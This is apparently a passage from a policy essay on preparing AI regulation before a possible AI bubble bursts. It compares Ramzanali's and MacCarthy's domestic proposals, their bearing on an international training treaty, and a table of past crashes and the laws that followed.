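Ramzanali recommends writing the laws before a crash, because lawmakers in a crisis choose from whatever is ready and drop reforms that take time to work out. In an interview for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as an example. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in an article before the 2008 crisis, and Congress created it in 2010. Many of the more ambitious ideas, such as letting post offices provide basic banking, got serious attention only about five years after the crisis.

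One agency is not much evidence, since many proposals written before 2008 went nowhere. But Basel III and the British audit dispute also fit the argument. In the audit dispute, the government spent months waiting for a plan that the railway directors had promised but not yet written.

Besides the public cloud, Ramzanali wants Congress to restrict the circular deals between chipmakers and their customers, separate the companies that develop AI models from those that own data centres, and create a regulator for digital markets. Laid-off technology workers could get public jobs. Ramzanali concedes that the right response would depend on how the crash happened.

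*Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) makes a similar case with fewer proposals. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would make data centres pay in advance for the power stations and grid connections built for them, so that households would not have to pay for them later. MacCarthy also wants governments to support practical uses of AI in areas such as health care and education, and to plan to buy unwanted energy infrastructure. In November 2025, MacCarthy thought language models were probably about as good as they would get. Results in 2026 have disproved this, but the proposals about electricity bills do not depend on it.

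Both programmes are domestic. Neither includes a cap on training or a plan for negotiating with China, and both would keep a lot of AI infrastructure in use. If Congress had only these drafts ready after a crash, it could pass a substantial reform and still leave the most dangerous kinds of AI development unrestricted.

Some of Ramzanali's proposals could still help with a treaty. Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would let officials learn who was renting large amounts of compute. Separating developers from data centres could also help officials detect training runs, because an independent data-centre owner has less reason than a developer to hide them. Supporters of international limits could try to add reporting requirements to such bills now, while still working on the treaty.

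They would also need to persuade a government to adopt a draft before the crash. Lord Monteagle had a finished bill, the responsible minister's support and a scandal that showed why it was needed, but the railway directors still defeated it.

| Crash | First major laws | International standard | Later weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | Commissioners of Railways, 1846 | None | Parliament abolished the commissioners in 1851 |
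| American railways, 1873 | State rate laws, 1874; Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | None | States repealed or weakened laws in 1875–78; Supreme Court limited the federal act in 1897 |
| Wall Street, 1929 | Securities Act and Glass–Steagall, 1933 | None | Congress repealed the core of Glass–Steagall in 1999 |
| Developing-country debt, 1982 | International Lending Supervision Act, 1983 | Basel I, 1988 | Basel II let large banks use their own risk models from 2004 |
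| Dot-com and telecom, 2000 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 2002 | None | Congress exempted many smaller companies from part of it in 2010 and 2012 |
| Banks, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Basel III, 2010 | Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2014 and 2018; the US had not applied the last part of Basel III by the start of 2026 |
| Crypto, 2022 | GENIUS Act, 2025, which the industry wanted | Non-binding standards, 2022–23 | Many countries applied the standards only partly |
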